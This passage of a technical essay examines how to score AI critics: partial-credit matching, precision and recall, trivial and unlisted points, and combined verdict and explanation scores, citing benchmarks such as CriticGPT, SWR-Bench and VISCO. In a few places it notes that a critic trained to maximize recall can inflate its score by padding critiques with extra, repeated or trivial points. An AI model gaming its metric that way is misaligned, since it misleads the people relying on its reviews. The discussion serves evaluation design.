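The scores rise by 12 or 13 points from the strictest rule to the most lenient, but VeriPhy's lead stays at about 21 points. Similarly, *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) reports that giving partial credit for overlapping issues did not change the order of the systems in reviews of scientific papers. Partial credit therefore seems to matter less for ranking critics than for comparing scores across papers.

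The rule for counting partial matches can still change what a critic appears to be good at. For flaws in the number of objects shown, VeriPhy had 10 whole and 8 partial matches out of 37, so its recall is 0.27 if only whole matches count and 0.49 if partial matches count too.

Li and colleagues take the strict approach and label a point "missing" if the critique covers only part of it. *Beyond Omission* allows half credit only where the list describes in advance what a half-right answer looks like. This keeps graders from inventing their own standard for each response. Publishing the counts of full and partial matches lets readers apply a different rule.

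Vague sentences can cause the opposite problem by earning too much credit. Suppose a critic writes only that "the function has problems with its loop, its inputs and its log file". A generous grader might match this to three of the four points and give it a recall of 0.75. Critique A scores 0.50, although it is far more useful to a programmer.

*One-to-one matching* limits this by letting each of the critic's points match at most one point in the reference critique. If the vague sentence counts as one point, its recall falls to 0.25. Xu and colleagues use a standard algorithm that pairs as many findings with flaws as possible without using any twice.

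One-to-one matching needs to apply to both precision and recall. *Tree-of-Concerns* lets each reference point match only one of the critic's points when it computes precision, so a critic can't gain by repeating itself. But its recall counts every reference point that matches any of the critic's points, so one broad statement can still earn credit for several reference points.

One-to-one matching works only if both lists split points equally finely. Critique A makes two points, so in the version with the split fatal flaw it could match at most two of the six reference points, a recall of 0.33. The rule would also have lowered many of the scores for human critiques in MetaCritique. A typical human critique there had 3.31 points and the reference had 7.02, so one-to-one matching could cover fewer than half of the reference points, yet the average recall was 61%. Some of that extra credit may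 be fair, because a single sentence can imply several small points.

Another defense is to require specific matches. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether reviewers notice that an answer cites a rule no longer in force. A reviewer gets credit only if it names the outdated clause and says that the clause is outdated. If it objects to the right clause on other grounds, the study counts the objection separately as a "misnamed" alarm. For the averaging function, an equivalent rule would require the critic to say where the fault is and what goes wrong.

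A critic can also raise its recall by writing more. In the study by Żurawicki and colleagues, GPT-5 covered 93% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted, but it listed 10.2 weaknesses per paper, while the human reviewers listed 5.6. DeepSeek-V3 listed 4.3 and covered 70%. GPT-5 may well be the better reviewer, but it also had more than twice as many chances to match as DeepSeek-V3. *Tree-of-Concerns* controls for this by having each system rank its points and counting only the first *K*.

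### Responses without flaws

If a response is correct, the reference critique lists no flaws, so recall is zero divided by zero. Wang and colleagues told their grading model to set recall to 0 whenever the reference critique has no points. This probably does little harm in their setting, where critiques compare two responses and nearly always contain at least one point. It would be a poor rule for a test set that includes correct responses. If half were correct, a critic that found every flaw and invented none would have an average recall of only 0.50.

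Setting recall to 1 for correct responses is no better, because on the same set, a critic that found 40% of the flaws in each flawed response and invented a flaw in every correct one would have an average recall of 0.70.

The simplest solution is to compute recall only on flawed responses and report separately how often the critic finds fault with correct ones. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* counts any finding on a correct answer as a false alarm. Its main measure is the share of faults caught minus the share of matched correct answers with a false alarm. This is like Youden's J, except that to catch a fault, the critic must identify the right clause and give the right reason. A critic that catches 90% of the faults and raises false alarms on 25% of the correct answers scores 0.65.

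Critiques can also praise a response, so an evaluator could measure recall on its strengths. Żurawicki and colleagues did this for papers, and the models covered 89% of the strengths that people had noted but only 79% of the weaknesses. Combining the two in one recall score would overstate how well critics find flaws.

### When a written code supplies the points

Some critics check a response against a written set of rules, such as a company policy or a professional code. The numbered clauses then serve as the points, so nobody has to decide how finely to split a critique. The evaluator lists the clauses that the response violates, and recall is the share of these that the critic names. If a response violates 5 of 40 clauses and the critic names 4 of the 5, the critic's recall is 0.80. The denominator excludes the other 35 clauses because the response doesn't violate them.

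A model can easily reach high recall here by reporting too many violations. In *PolicyGuard*, models given only instructions found 55% to 96% of the violated policies, depending on the model and the contract, but typically only 15% to 50% of the violations they reported were real.

Noticing that a response breaks some rule is also easier than naming the rule, so *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports a separate figure for each. The figure for noticing is a verdict score, and only the figure for naming the rule is comparable to clause-level recall.

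*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistants help professionals break the rules of their own profession. Its 3,433 requests, such as drafting a misleading letter to a client, conflict with particular clauses of fifteen Russian professional codes. A model judged whether each assistant's answer violated the clause. The judge was given the clause, which made its task easier than searching a whole code for violations. On 1,200 answers, its verdicts agreed closely with those of human specialists (Cohen's kappa 0.84).

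Only some clauses of a code are suitable for such a test. Anichkov and colleagues read 745 clauses and found that a written answer could violate only 155 of them. Many of the rest state no rule or are too general to apply to a text.

When the judge found a violation, it had to quote the offending passage. A program then searched for the quotation in the answer, which shows how much a score can depend on strict text matching. The figures cover 1,343 verdicts on clauses that prohibit something:

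| Matching rule | Quotations found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 837 | 0.62 |
| Ignoring formatting symbols | 1,125 | 0.84 |
| Also accepting shortened or reordered quotations | 1,258 | 0.94 |

Only 85 of the judge's quotations (6%) did not occur in the answer at all, although the strict rule would count more than a third as made up. In 288 cases, the judge had only left out symbols such as the asterisks that mark bold text. Exact matching can also lower recall by missing points for the same reason, so a program that looks for the exact words of a reference point should at least remove formatting first.

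A correct quotation proves only that the answer contains those words. To test whether the verdicts depended on the clause, Anichkov and colleagues took 300 answers that the judge had called violations and replaced the clause it was shown. The judge withdrew 91% of its verdicts when the new clause came from another profession's code, so it was clearly using the clause, but only 69% when the new clause came from the same code.

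Some of the verdicts it kept were probably right. The researchers read 30 of the pairs with a clause from the same code and found that the new clause applied in 9. One passage can violate several clauses, and a reference list that names only one gives a critic no credit for naming another that applies equally well.

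## Counting false, trivial and unlisted points

Adding a point to a critique can raise its recall by matching a listed flaw but can never lower it, so the four false points in critique B of the averaging function don't reduce its recall. Even a complaint with a 5% chance of matching another listed flaw raises expected recall, although a reader would have to check about 20 such complaints for every match. Recall alone therefore favors long critiques, and models trained to maximize it can learn to raise their scores by adding more points.

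Clause-level precision makes the extra complaints count against the critic. Evaluators use two versions of it:

match precision = points that match the reference critique / all points in the critique

truth precision = true points / all points in the critique

| | Points | Match precision | Truth precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique A | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Critique B | 10 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 1.00 |
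| Critique C | 3 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.25 |

The two versions of precision differ only for critique B, because only B makes true points that are missing from the reference. Match precision takes less work to measure because the grader needs only the reference list. For truth precision, someone has to check every claim against the response. Neither is enough without recall, since a critic that reports one obvious flaw and stops has a precision of 1.

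### CriticGPT and the cost of longer critiques

The CriticGPT study in 2024 was an early large test of false and trivial points. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. A second test set contained natural bugs that a contractor had already noticed in ChatGPT's code.

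Contractors then compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. They rated on scales from 1 to 7 whether each critique included the known bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained at least one "fake problem" or at least one nitpick. They also rated its conciseness and overall quality.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes nitpicks as small, unhelpful complaints. CriticGPT made one about the file-opening function described earlier. After correctly pointing out the insecure path check, it objected that the function opens files only for reading. That is true, but nobody had asked for a function that writes to files.

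On the natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. OpenAI attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to CriticGPT producing fewer nitpicks and invented problems. CriticGPT still produced far more of both than human reviewers, although the humans also made fewer comments.

To study the effect of length, McAleese and colleagues sampled 28 critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest score:

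score = predicted human rating + length bonus × number of passages criticized

The researchers tried four sizes of bonus, which produced critiques averaging roughly two to five passages. Longer critiques missed fewer severe problems but were more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented bug. The researchers could not tell which balance was best for training other models, because they would have had to repeat the whole data collection and training for each balance.

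Part of this trade-off is arithmetic. Suppose 20% of a critic's points are false, whatever the length of the critique. A critique with two points then has a 36% chance of containing at least one false point, and a critique with five has a 67% chance, but precision is 0.80 in both cases. Evaluators therefore need to count the false points to find out whether later points are worse than earlier ones, because asking whether a critique contains "at least one fake problem" can't show this.

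Trębacz and colleagues found the same trade-off in OpenAI's later code reviewer when they varied its instructions from reporting only the most critical and certain issues to sharing as many findings as possible. They chose to give up some recall for precision. But the reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when they let it read the whole codebase and run code, so a better critic can improve on both measures even if a given critic may have to trade one for the other.

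### Precision on real pull requests

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested review tools on 1,000 pull requests from popular Python projects. Human reviewers had asked for changes in half of them, and these changes form the reference. The other half are "clean", meaning reviewers requested no changes. The table shows four tools that all used the same model, DeepSeek-R1. Precision here is match precision.

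| Tool | Points per pull request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-Review | 1.66 | 14.6% | 25.5% | 18.6% |
| LLM-Review | 2.44 | 9.8% | 25.6% | 14.2% |
| CR-Agent | 3.36 | 5.4% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid-Review | 7.95 | 3.3% | 28.4% | 6.0% |

Hybrid-Review, which also gives the model warnings from conventional code-checking software, has the highest recall. It made nearly five times as many points as PR-Review, but its recall is 3 percentage points higher and its F1 is a third as high. CR-Agent's results show that a longer critique doesn't guarantee higher recall. The models are from 2025, so newer ones may well score higher, but the comparison between tools still shows that longer critiques can lower F1.

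Precision also depends on the share of clean pull requests, because every comment on a clean pull request counts as false. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PR-Review had a precision of 16.7% overall but 30% to 44% on pull requests with listed changes, depending on how many changes were listed. The published figures imply that about 650 of its 1,101 unmatched points were comments on clean pull requests.

Zeng and colleagues read 100 of these unmatched points, all about how the code behaves, and sorted them by cause. In 48 cases, the tool had ignored the surrounding code. For example, it warned that a line would crash if a variable was not list-like, although the same commit had created the variable as a list-like object. Another 17 points flagged a change as risky only because it was large, and 16 were too vague to act on. Those 33 points may waste a programmer's time without stating anything false.

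Some evidence suggests that people value what these counts measure. Three experts each chose the better review in 1,000 pairs. An automatic rule that preferred the review with more matches and fewer unmatched points agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa 0.53 to 0.62, against 0.56 to 0.63). When the same model gave each review an overall score from 1 to 10, kappa was only 0.31 to 0.45.

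Scores are much higher on MCR-Bench, a set of 2,269 tasks built from pull requests with several rounds of review (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *From Static to Dynamic*). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest recall (0.63), with a precision of 0.58. DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest precision (0.63), with a recall of 0.46. Scores are probably higher than on SWR-Bench because the models are newer, MCR-Bench has no set of clean pull requests, and the critic sees the earlier discussion, which may already mention a flaw that is still open.

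Four programmers sorted the false positives on MCR-Bench. In 32.5% of them, the critic had reported a flaw that the author had already fixed. Another 27.8% were suggestions or speculative worries presented as defects, and 22.4% occurred because the critic didn't know the conventions of the project or field.

### When the reference leaves out real flaws

Match precision treats an unlisted flaw as if the critic had invented it. This can change which critique scores higher, as it does for the averaging function:

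| F1 calculated from | Critique A | Critique B | Critique C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match precision and recall, four listed flaws | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Truth precision, recall on the four listed flaws | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Precision and recall after adding the two unlisted flaws | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

With the original list, critique B has a precision of 4/10 and a recall of 4/4, so its F1 is 0.57, below critique A's 0.67. Once the list includes the altered input and the unchecked invalid readings, B's precision is 6/10 and its recall is 6/6, for an F1 of 0.75. A's precision is still perfect, but its recall falls from 2/4 to 2/6, which lowers its F1 to 0.50 and puts it below B.

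The middle row, which follows MetaCritique's rules, already reverses the order. It still overstates the recall of A and C because it doesn't count the two unlisted flaws they missed.

In some settings, most apparent false alarms are real flaws. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examines 27 cases in which Claude models rejected a software patch labeled correct. In 24 of them, the reviewer named a real defect. Of these defects, 18 were also in the official fix, 5 lay outside the issue the patch was meant to solve, and 1 lay within it. In the remaining three cases, one claimed defect did not exist, and coders could not verify the other two.

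The coders also judged 27 rejections of wrong patches, included as decoys. They found that 24 of these reported a real defect within the issue, but 5 of the 24 did not match the known defect. Match precision would count those five as false.

Responses that a person has called perfect can have unlisted flaws too. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not involving code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of the gap is a selection effect, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized.

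Human reviewers may also never look where a flaw is. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual points from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Gemini 3.0 had reported a problem in one paper's raw code, and one of the scientists remarked that it might invalidate the paper's core data and that a human reviewer would not have opened the code to find it. A scorer using human reviews as the reference would probably have counted this point as false.

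The share of unmatched points that are real evidently varies with the critic and the material, so an evaluator has to measure it rather than assume from these examples that most are real. Zeng and colleagues read 100 unmatched points, and unless they assumed that the reference was complete, at most 3 (those in the category "other") could have been real flaws that the human reviewers had missed.

### Judging the unmatched points

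The most direct remedy is to have experts judge the points that match nothing in the reference. A random sample is enough for an estimate. PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro had 220 matches and 1,101 unmatched points. If experts judged a random 100 of the unmatched points and found 20 real, about 220 of the 1,101 would be real, and estimated precision would rise from 17% to 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 41%. The experts should not know which critic made each point.

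*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) has a model judge every comment instead. Each of its 174 pull requests has only one known defect, so a critic that makes five distinct points can't have a match precision above 0.20. The judge therefore decides whether each comment identifies the known defect, makes a valid suggestion about something else, or does neither. The "usefulness rate" is the share of comments in the first two groups, and a separate score gives the share of known defects that the critic finds.

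The two scores can differ widely. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, had a usefulness rate of 78.0% but found only 8.1% of the known defects. The best critics found about a third of them.

Judging an unlisted point is harder than matching a listed one. In the CriticGPT study, contractors agreed more often on whether a critique included the known bug than on whether it contained nitpicks. Three expert developers labeled 60 comments for Pereira and colleagues, and their pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. The model judge matched the majority label on 71.7% of the comments. Three model judges gave consistently different usefulness rates for the same comments, so only scores from the same judge are comparable.

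Another remedy is *pooling*, in which evaluators collect points from several critics, verify them, and add the valid ones to the reference. *AACR-Bench* (2026) combines human and model-written review comments, removes duplicates, and has more than 80 software engineers verify the result. Pooling works because critics find different flaws. When Zeng and colleagues ran one model five times on SWR-Bench, only 27 listed changes turned up in all five runs.

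A pool is biased toward the critics that contributed to it. If only critiques A and C had contributed to the pool for the averaging function, the two unlisted flaws would still be missing and critique B would still be marked down for reporting them. When a new critic joins the comparison, someone has to judge its unmatched points and, if the list grows, recalculate every critic's recall. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their test on known issues, which could not show whether new findings were correct.

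Experts can record more than true or false. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use three labels for proposed errors in mathematical proofs:

- *Not real*: the error does not exist.
- *Minor*: the error exists but does not invalidate the proof.
- *Substantial*: the error invalidates the proof.

In their system, one model searches the whole proof and then smaller pieces of it for possible errors. A second model receives the full proof with one proposed error at a time and labels that error. The system rejects the proof only if the second model is confident enough that at least one error is substantial. On a set of competition problems, it rejected 70% of flawed proofs while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. Repeated votes on the whole proof rejected 38% of flawed proofs under the same limit. The researchers chose the cutoffs on the test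 set, so both figures may be somewhat optimistic.

The labels are equally useful for scoring critiques. Suppose "substantial" means that a flaw makes the averaging function fail at its main task:

| | Substantial | Minor | Not real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Critique B | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Critique C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Unlike an F1 score, these counts show that B's longer critique adds four minor flaws and four invented ones to what A found. They also show that C found nothing serious.

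Judging one claim also seems easier than judging a whole response. On research-level proofs, the same model had an AUC of 0.90 when judging single proposed errors and 0.68 when judging whole proofs, though the two figures measure different tasks. Because a model assigns the labels in this system, anyone who uses the method should compare a sample of the labels with expert judgments.

Whether an error is minor or substantial depends on how the work will be used. Nie and colleagues note that an error can be acceptable in a proof sketch, while an equally small one can cause a serious accident in production. For example, a crash on an empty list hardly matters in a one-off analysis but could matter a great deal in software that controls a machine.

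### Repeated points

A critic can raise its precision by repeating itself. If critique C mentions the misleading description five times in different words, five of its seven statements are true, and a naive count raises its precision from 1/3 to 5/7. The critique is no more useful and takes longer to read.

The solution is to merge statements that make the same point before counting, which keeps critique C at 0.33. Zeng and colleagues do this for true points by counting each listed change once, however many comments match it. The usefulness rate in CR-Bench-v2 counts comments instead, so five comments about the same defect would all count as useful unless the judge marked some of them down.

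Repeated false points need merging too, or a critic that makes one false point three times will look worse than a critic that makes two different ones. In a review with several rounds, though, it makes sense to count a repeated false alarm once per round, because the programmer has to deal with it each time.

### True but trivial points

Benchmarks treat trivial points very differently. In MCR-Bench, 22% of the listed defects are cosmetic, such as misspellings or misaligned text, and a critic gets full credit for finding one. Zeng and colleagues dropped pull requests whose only listed changes concerned documentation or formatting. On a clean pull request, a correct comment about a typo counts as a false positive. The usefulness rate in CR-Bench-v2 counts stylistic suggestions as successes, so Gemini Code Assist's 78.0% may include many trivial comments.

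If nitpicks count as true points, a critic can offset its false points by adding more nitpicks. Suppose a critique makes four serious points, two true and two false, so its precision is 0.50. Adding 20 correct remarks about spelling and layout would raise its precision to 22/24, or 0.92, if they counted as true. Counting them as false would lower it to 2/24, or 0.08, which penalizes a harmless remark as much as an invented bug. Leaving them out keeps precision at 0.50.

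The best default for precision is to leave nitpicks out, provided the evaluator also reports how many the critic makes per response. Otherwise, a critic could add any number of nitpicks to its two serious points and its reported results would be the same. If the misleading description in critique C counts as trivial, this rule gives the critique a precision of 0/2, which is reasonable because its other two points are false.

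A critic that helps people should lose points for nitpicks, because they take time to read. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a correct comment can have negative value, for example when it reports a typo in someone's personal research notebook. If such a comment takes two minutes to check and saves one, the reader loses a minute. In the earlier code-review example, the reader lost 30 minutes to a false alarm, 10 checking it and 20 more in wasted work, so 20 nitpicks would do less harm than one invented bug. The penalty would be different for a critic helping an author check the final proofs of a book, because that author wants to hear about every typo.

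## Combining verdict and critique scores

One critic can score higher than another on verdicts but lower on critiques. Suppose critic P gives the right verdict on 90% of responses and a correct explanation on 30%, while critic Q gives the right verdict on 70% and a correct explanation on 60%. Assume for now that every response is flawed and so needs an explanation. Ranking P and Q requires deciding how many correct verdicts to give up for each additional correct explanation. A *combined score* expresses that tradeoff as a formula.

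### The forms of a combined score

Let *v* be the verdict score and *e* the explanation score, both between 0 and 1. Calculating the last two forms in the table requires results for each response, so *v* and *e* alone give only a range of possible values for them.

| Form | How it works | Critic P | Critic Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.5*v* + 0.5*e* | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Weighted sum, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8*v* + 0.2*e* | 0.78 | 0.68 |
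| Geometric mean | √(*v* × *e*) | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Product | *v* × *e* | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Gate | Half credit for a right verdict, and the other half if the explanation is right too | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.65 |
| Joint score | Share of responses with both right | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.60 |

A weighted sum lets better verdicts make up for worse critiques at a fixed rate. P scores higher than Q once the verdict's weight exceeds 0.6. A weighted sum makes sense when the two outputs serve separate purposes, for example when a filter uses the verdicts and programmers read the critiques.

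The geometric mean rewards balance. Doubling either part has the same effect, so a small gain in the weaker part counts for more than an equal gain in the stronger one. For P, one extra point on explanations is worth three on verdicts. With the harmonic mean it is worth nine. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) points out that this mean gives each part an effective weight proportional to one over the square of its score. The product always ranks critics in the same order as the geometric mean, which is its square root.

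A gate treats an explanation as worthless if the verdict is wrong. Kong and colleagues used a gate to grade critiques of proofs, Wang and colleagues use one as a training reward, and Shao and colleagues use a product. If a gate gives half credit for the verdict, a critic still gets some credit for guessing it correctly. The joint score gives no credit for a lucky guess, but it also gives none for a critique that describes the real flaw and then reaches the wrong verdict, even though a person could still use that critique.

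If one critic scores higher on both verdicts and critiques, the sums, the means and the product all rank it first. The choice among them matters only when critics have different strengths, and benchmarks in other areas differ in how often that happens. In *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long texts, replacing the harmonic mean with an arithmetic or geometric one moved none of the 26 models more than three places. In *PRISM-VLM*, which tests small vision-language models, the arithmetic and harmonic rankings differed by up to ten places.

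### Why two averages don't give the joint score

Suppose a critic's verdicts are right on 80 of 100 responses and its explanations on 60. The number with both right depends on whether the mistakes fall on the same responses:

| | Mistakes overlap as much as possible | Mistakes are independent | Mistakes never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| Only the verdict right | 20 | 32 | 40 |
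| Only the explanation right | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 8 | 0 |

All three columns have the same *v* and *e*, so any formula that uses only those two averages gives them the same score. But a developer who needs both the verdict and the critique to be right would get 60 usable outputs in one column and 40 in another. In general, the joint score lies between *v* + *e* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *v* and *e*.

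The joint score is probably close to the top of its range for most critics, because Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always came with wrong critiques. At the top of the range, P's joint score is 0.30 and Q's is 0.60. But the evaluator already has the verdict and critique results for each response, so they can count the responses with both right instead of estimating the joint score.

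The product of the two averages equals the joint score if the mistakes are independent, as in the middle column, or if *e* is calculated only from the responses with correct verdicts, as in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. There, Li and colleagues report that 75.0% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on a set of hard comparisons came with a supporting explanation, compared with 85.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' joint scores were much further apart, at 20.3% and 76.9%, because GPT-4o-mini was right on only about 27% of the comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 89.7%.

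An equal-weight average would give GPT-4o-mini 51%, two and a half times its joint score. Its 75.0% critique score also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 25% to 100%, because the model gave few correct verdicts to examine.

### VISCO and the geometric mean

*VISCO* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark that combines verdict and critique scores. In it, 24 vision-language models critiqued 1,645 answers to questions about images. Each answer had up to five reasoning steps. The critic judged every step and the final answer, and explained what was wrong with any step it called incorrect.

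Wu and colleagues calculated three F1 scores, treating errors as the positive class. One covers the verdicts on final answers and another the verdicts on steps. The third covers explanations, and it counts a faulty step as found only if the critic also explains the error correctly. GPT-4o decided this by comparing each explanation with ones that people had written. The combined score, VISCore, is the geometric mean of the three:

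VISCore = (F1 for answers × F1 for steps × F1 for explanations)^(1/3)

They chose the geometric mean to penalize models that guess verdicts but can't explain them. The table compares it with an ordinary average for five of the models. The last row shows a hypothetical critic that calls everything incorrect and explains nothing, with scores calculated from the published error counts.

| Critic | Answers | Steps | Explanations | VISCore | Ordinary average |
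|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.0 | 57.2 | 39.8 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.8 | 58.1 | 37.6 | 51.3 | 52.5 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 53.9 | 50.9 | 28.2 | 42.6 | 44.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | 37.1 | 31.1 | 11.0 | 23.3 | 26.4 |
| Prometheus-Vision-13B | 38.0 | 37.8 | 5.0 | 19.3 | 26.9 |
| Always "incorrect", no explanations | 46.8 | 38.7 | 0 | 0 | 28.5 |

Under an ordinary average, the useless critic would beat both of the smaller models. Prometheus-Vision-13B would also rank just above InternVL2-8B, although it explained far fewer errors. The geometric mean reverses both results. It makes little difference to the leading models, whose three scores are closer together. A trained annotator scored 86.5 on a sample of 265 answers but had access to the correct answers, so the comparison with the models is not quite fair.

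To check the formula, people compared pairs of model-written critiques on 200 items and chose the better one. VISCore agreed with their choices more than the ordinary average did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.58 against 0.42. Wu and colleagues attribute this to explanations, which influence VISCore more and which people also cared about most.

VISCore counts a critic's ability to find faulty steps twice. A critic gets credit for explaining a faulty step only if it has also rejected that step, so the explanation score already includes this ability, and VISCore then multiplies that score by the step score. The explanation F1 is close to a joint score for steps, so an evaluator who cares mainly about usable critiques could report it alone.

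### RPCBench and the multiplied detection rate

Chen, Wu and Chang (2026), in *RPCBench*, multiplied scores for a related task in which models criticize a user's request. They gave 11 models 4,623 requests for recommendations, each with a faulty premise, without telling the models to look for a fault. In one example, the user wants a book with a font larger than 12 points, but the catalog doesn't list font sizes.

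The *detection rate* is the share of requests in which the model notices the problem. For those requests only, graders also score how well the model locates the cause and how well it handles the problem, for example by asking a question or declining. Then:

combined score = detection rate × harmonic mean of localization and handling

| Model | Detection | Localization | Handling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
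| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.591 | 0.913 | 0.869 | 0.526 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.596 | 0.917 | 0.826 | 0.518 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.600 | 0.885 | 0.802 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.553 | 0.516 | 0.102 |

Multiplying by the detection rate is right here because localization and handling are scored only on the faults that the model noticed. Multiplying makes each missed fault count as zero. Averaging the three scores would give Llama 3.1 8B 0.42, even though it missed 81% of the faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest detection rate of the 11 models but ranked seventh overall because it was weaker at locating and handling the faults it noticed.

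The harmonic mean still combines averages, so good localization on one request can make up for poor localization on another. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated the harmonic mean for each request and averaged the results. The scores fell by only about 0.01, and only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro swapped places in the ranking. The two versions agree closely partly because most models scored high on both localization and handling, which left little room for mismatches. If a critic has very uneven scores, as P does, its score could fall much more.

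Every request in the main test is faulty, so the researchers also tested the models on 400 of them alongside repaired versions. The models objected to 49.45% of the faulty requests and only 0.55% of the repaired ones, so they were not objecting at random. The combined score doesn't include this result, so a reader needs both to judge a model.

### Correct responses that need no explanation

A test set for critics usually includes correct responses, which have no flaw to explain. As with recall, setting *e* to 0 or 1 for these would distort the average.

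The strict score avoids the problem because it requires an explanation only when a response is flawed. Li, Lin and Ye (2026), in *Grounding Generative Verification in 3D Content*, used it to test how well ten models judge whether 3D objects and animations meet stated requirements. When a requirement was violated, the model had to name it. They calculated balanced accuracy using the strict score and averaged it over ten tasks.

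| Critic | Verdict only | With explanations | Flawed items rejected | Correct rejections with a valid explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4 | 65.8 | 61.0% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.4 | 57.8 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.9 | 59.6 | 53.3% | 82.1% |
| GLM-4.6V | 55.0 | 50.9 | 22.6% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.2 | 22.1 | 98.9% | 49.0% |

GPT-5.6-Sol ranked below Gemini 3.8 Flash on verdicts alone, but above it when explanations also counted. Across all ten models, 36.5% of the 9,488 correct rejections had an explanation that failed the check.

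The size of the drop is a poor measure of explanation quality. GLM-4.6V lost only 4.1 points, even though more than a third of its explanations failed. The drop was small because the model rejected few flawed items.

A critic that accepts every item scores 50.0 on this measure, as it would on ordinary balanced accuracy, and four of the ten models scored lower. The harmonic mean would give that critic zero.

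### Scales, hidden weights and zeros

The parts of a combined score often have different scales. *MM-CRITIC* (2025) reports accuracy from 0 to 1 and a critique score from 0 to 10, where the reference critique counts as an 8. If the two were added, the critique score would almost entirely determine the sum. Dividing the critique score by 10 puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, but the same number may still mean different things. For example, 0.8 means 80% accuracy on one scale and a critique rated equal to the reference on the other.

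For example, suppose the verdict scores of P and Q are balanced accuracies. A critic that guesses would get 0.50 for verdicts and about 0 for explanations. Rescaling the verdict scores so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect score stays at 1 changes P's 0.90 to 0.80 and Q's 0.70 to 0.40. With equal weights, P now leads 0.55 to 0.50, and under the geometric mean they tie at 0.49. Q led before the rescaling partly because the verdict scores included credit that guessing would also earn.

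Some indexes rescale each part so that the worst system in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. The result depends on which other systems are included. Suppose a third critic scores 0.50 on verdicts and 0.20 on explanations. After rescaling, Q beats P by 0.75 to 0.63 with equal weights. If the third critic scores 0.65 and 0 instead, P beats Q by 0.75 to 0.60, although the original scores of P and Q are the same. Setting 0 and 1 at fixed points, such as the scores for guessing and perfect performance, avoids this.

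A combined score can also give one kind of measure more weight by including more measures of that kind. *FinTrace* (2026) averages nine measures equally, but a model judges six of them, so the judged measures carry 67% of the total. In VISCore, two of the three parts are verdict scores. *FinTrace* reports that its ranking barely changed when the six judged measures together got the same weight as the other three (a rank correlation of 0.974). An evaluator can run the same check on a critic's score in a few minutes.

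Rescaling that sets the worst system to 0 is also a problem for products and geometric means, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. That is reasonable if a critic explained nothing correctly, but not if it merely came last. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organizations use AI, replaces zeros with 0.000000001. This makes the calculation possible, but the score stays close to zero. With 0.90 on the other part, the geometric mean would be 0.00003. Raising the minimum to 0.01 would make it 0.09, so the result would depend on an arbitrary constant. It is better to use a scale that doesn't turn last place into a zero, and to keep the zeros of critics that explained nothing correctly.

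### One number or several

A single number is useful for ranking critics. For example, a team that saves 40 versions of a critic during training needs a rule for picking one, and a fixed formula is quicker and harder to manipulate than a discussion of 40 pairs of scores. The OECD, which publishes many composite indexes, considers them much easier to interpret than many separate indicators, but warns that people often misread them when it is unclear how they were built.

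The formula should follow from how people will use the critic, and the evaluator should choose it before seeing the scores. A joint score suits a system that needs both a correct verdict and a usable explanation. Where one kind of error is intolerable, a limit is clearer than a weight. For example, the evaluator could pick the version of the critic with the best explanations among those that reject at most 5% of correct responses. If the system will discard the critiques, the evaluator doesn't need a combined score.

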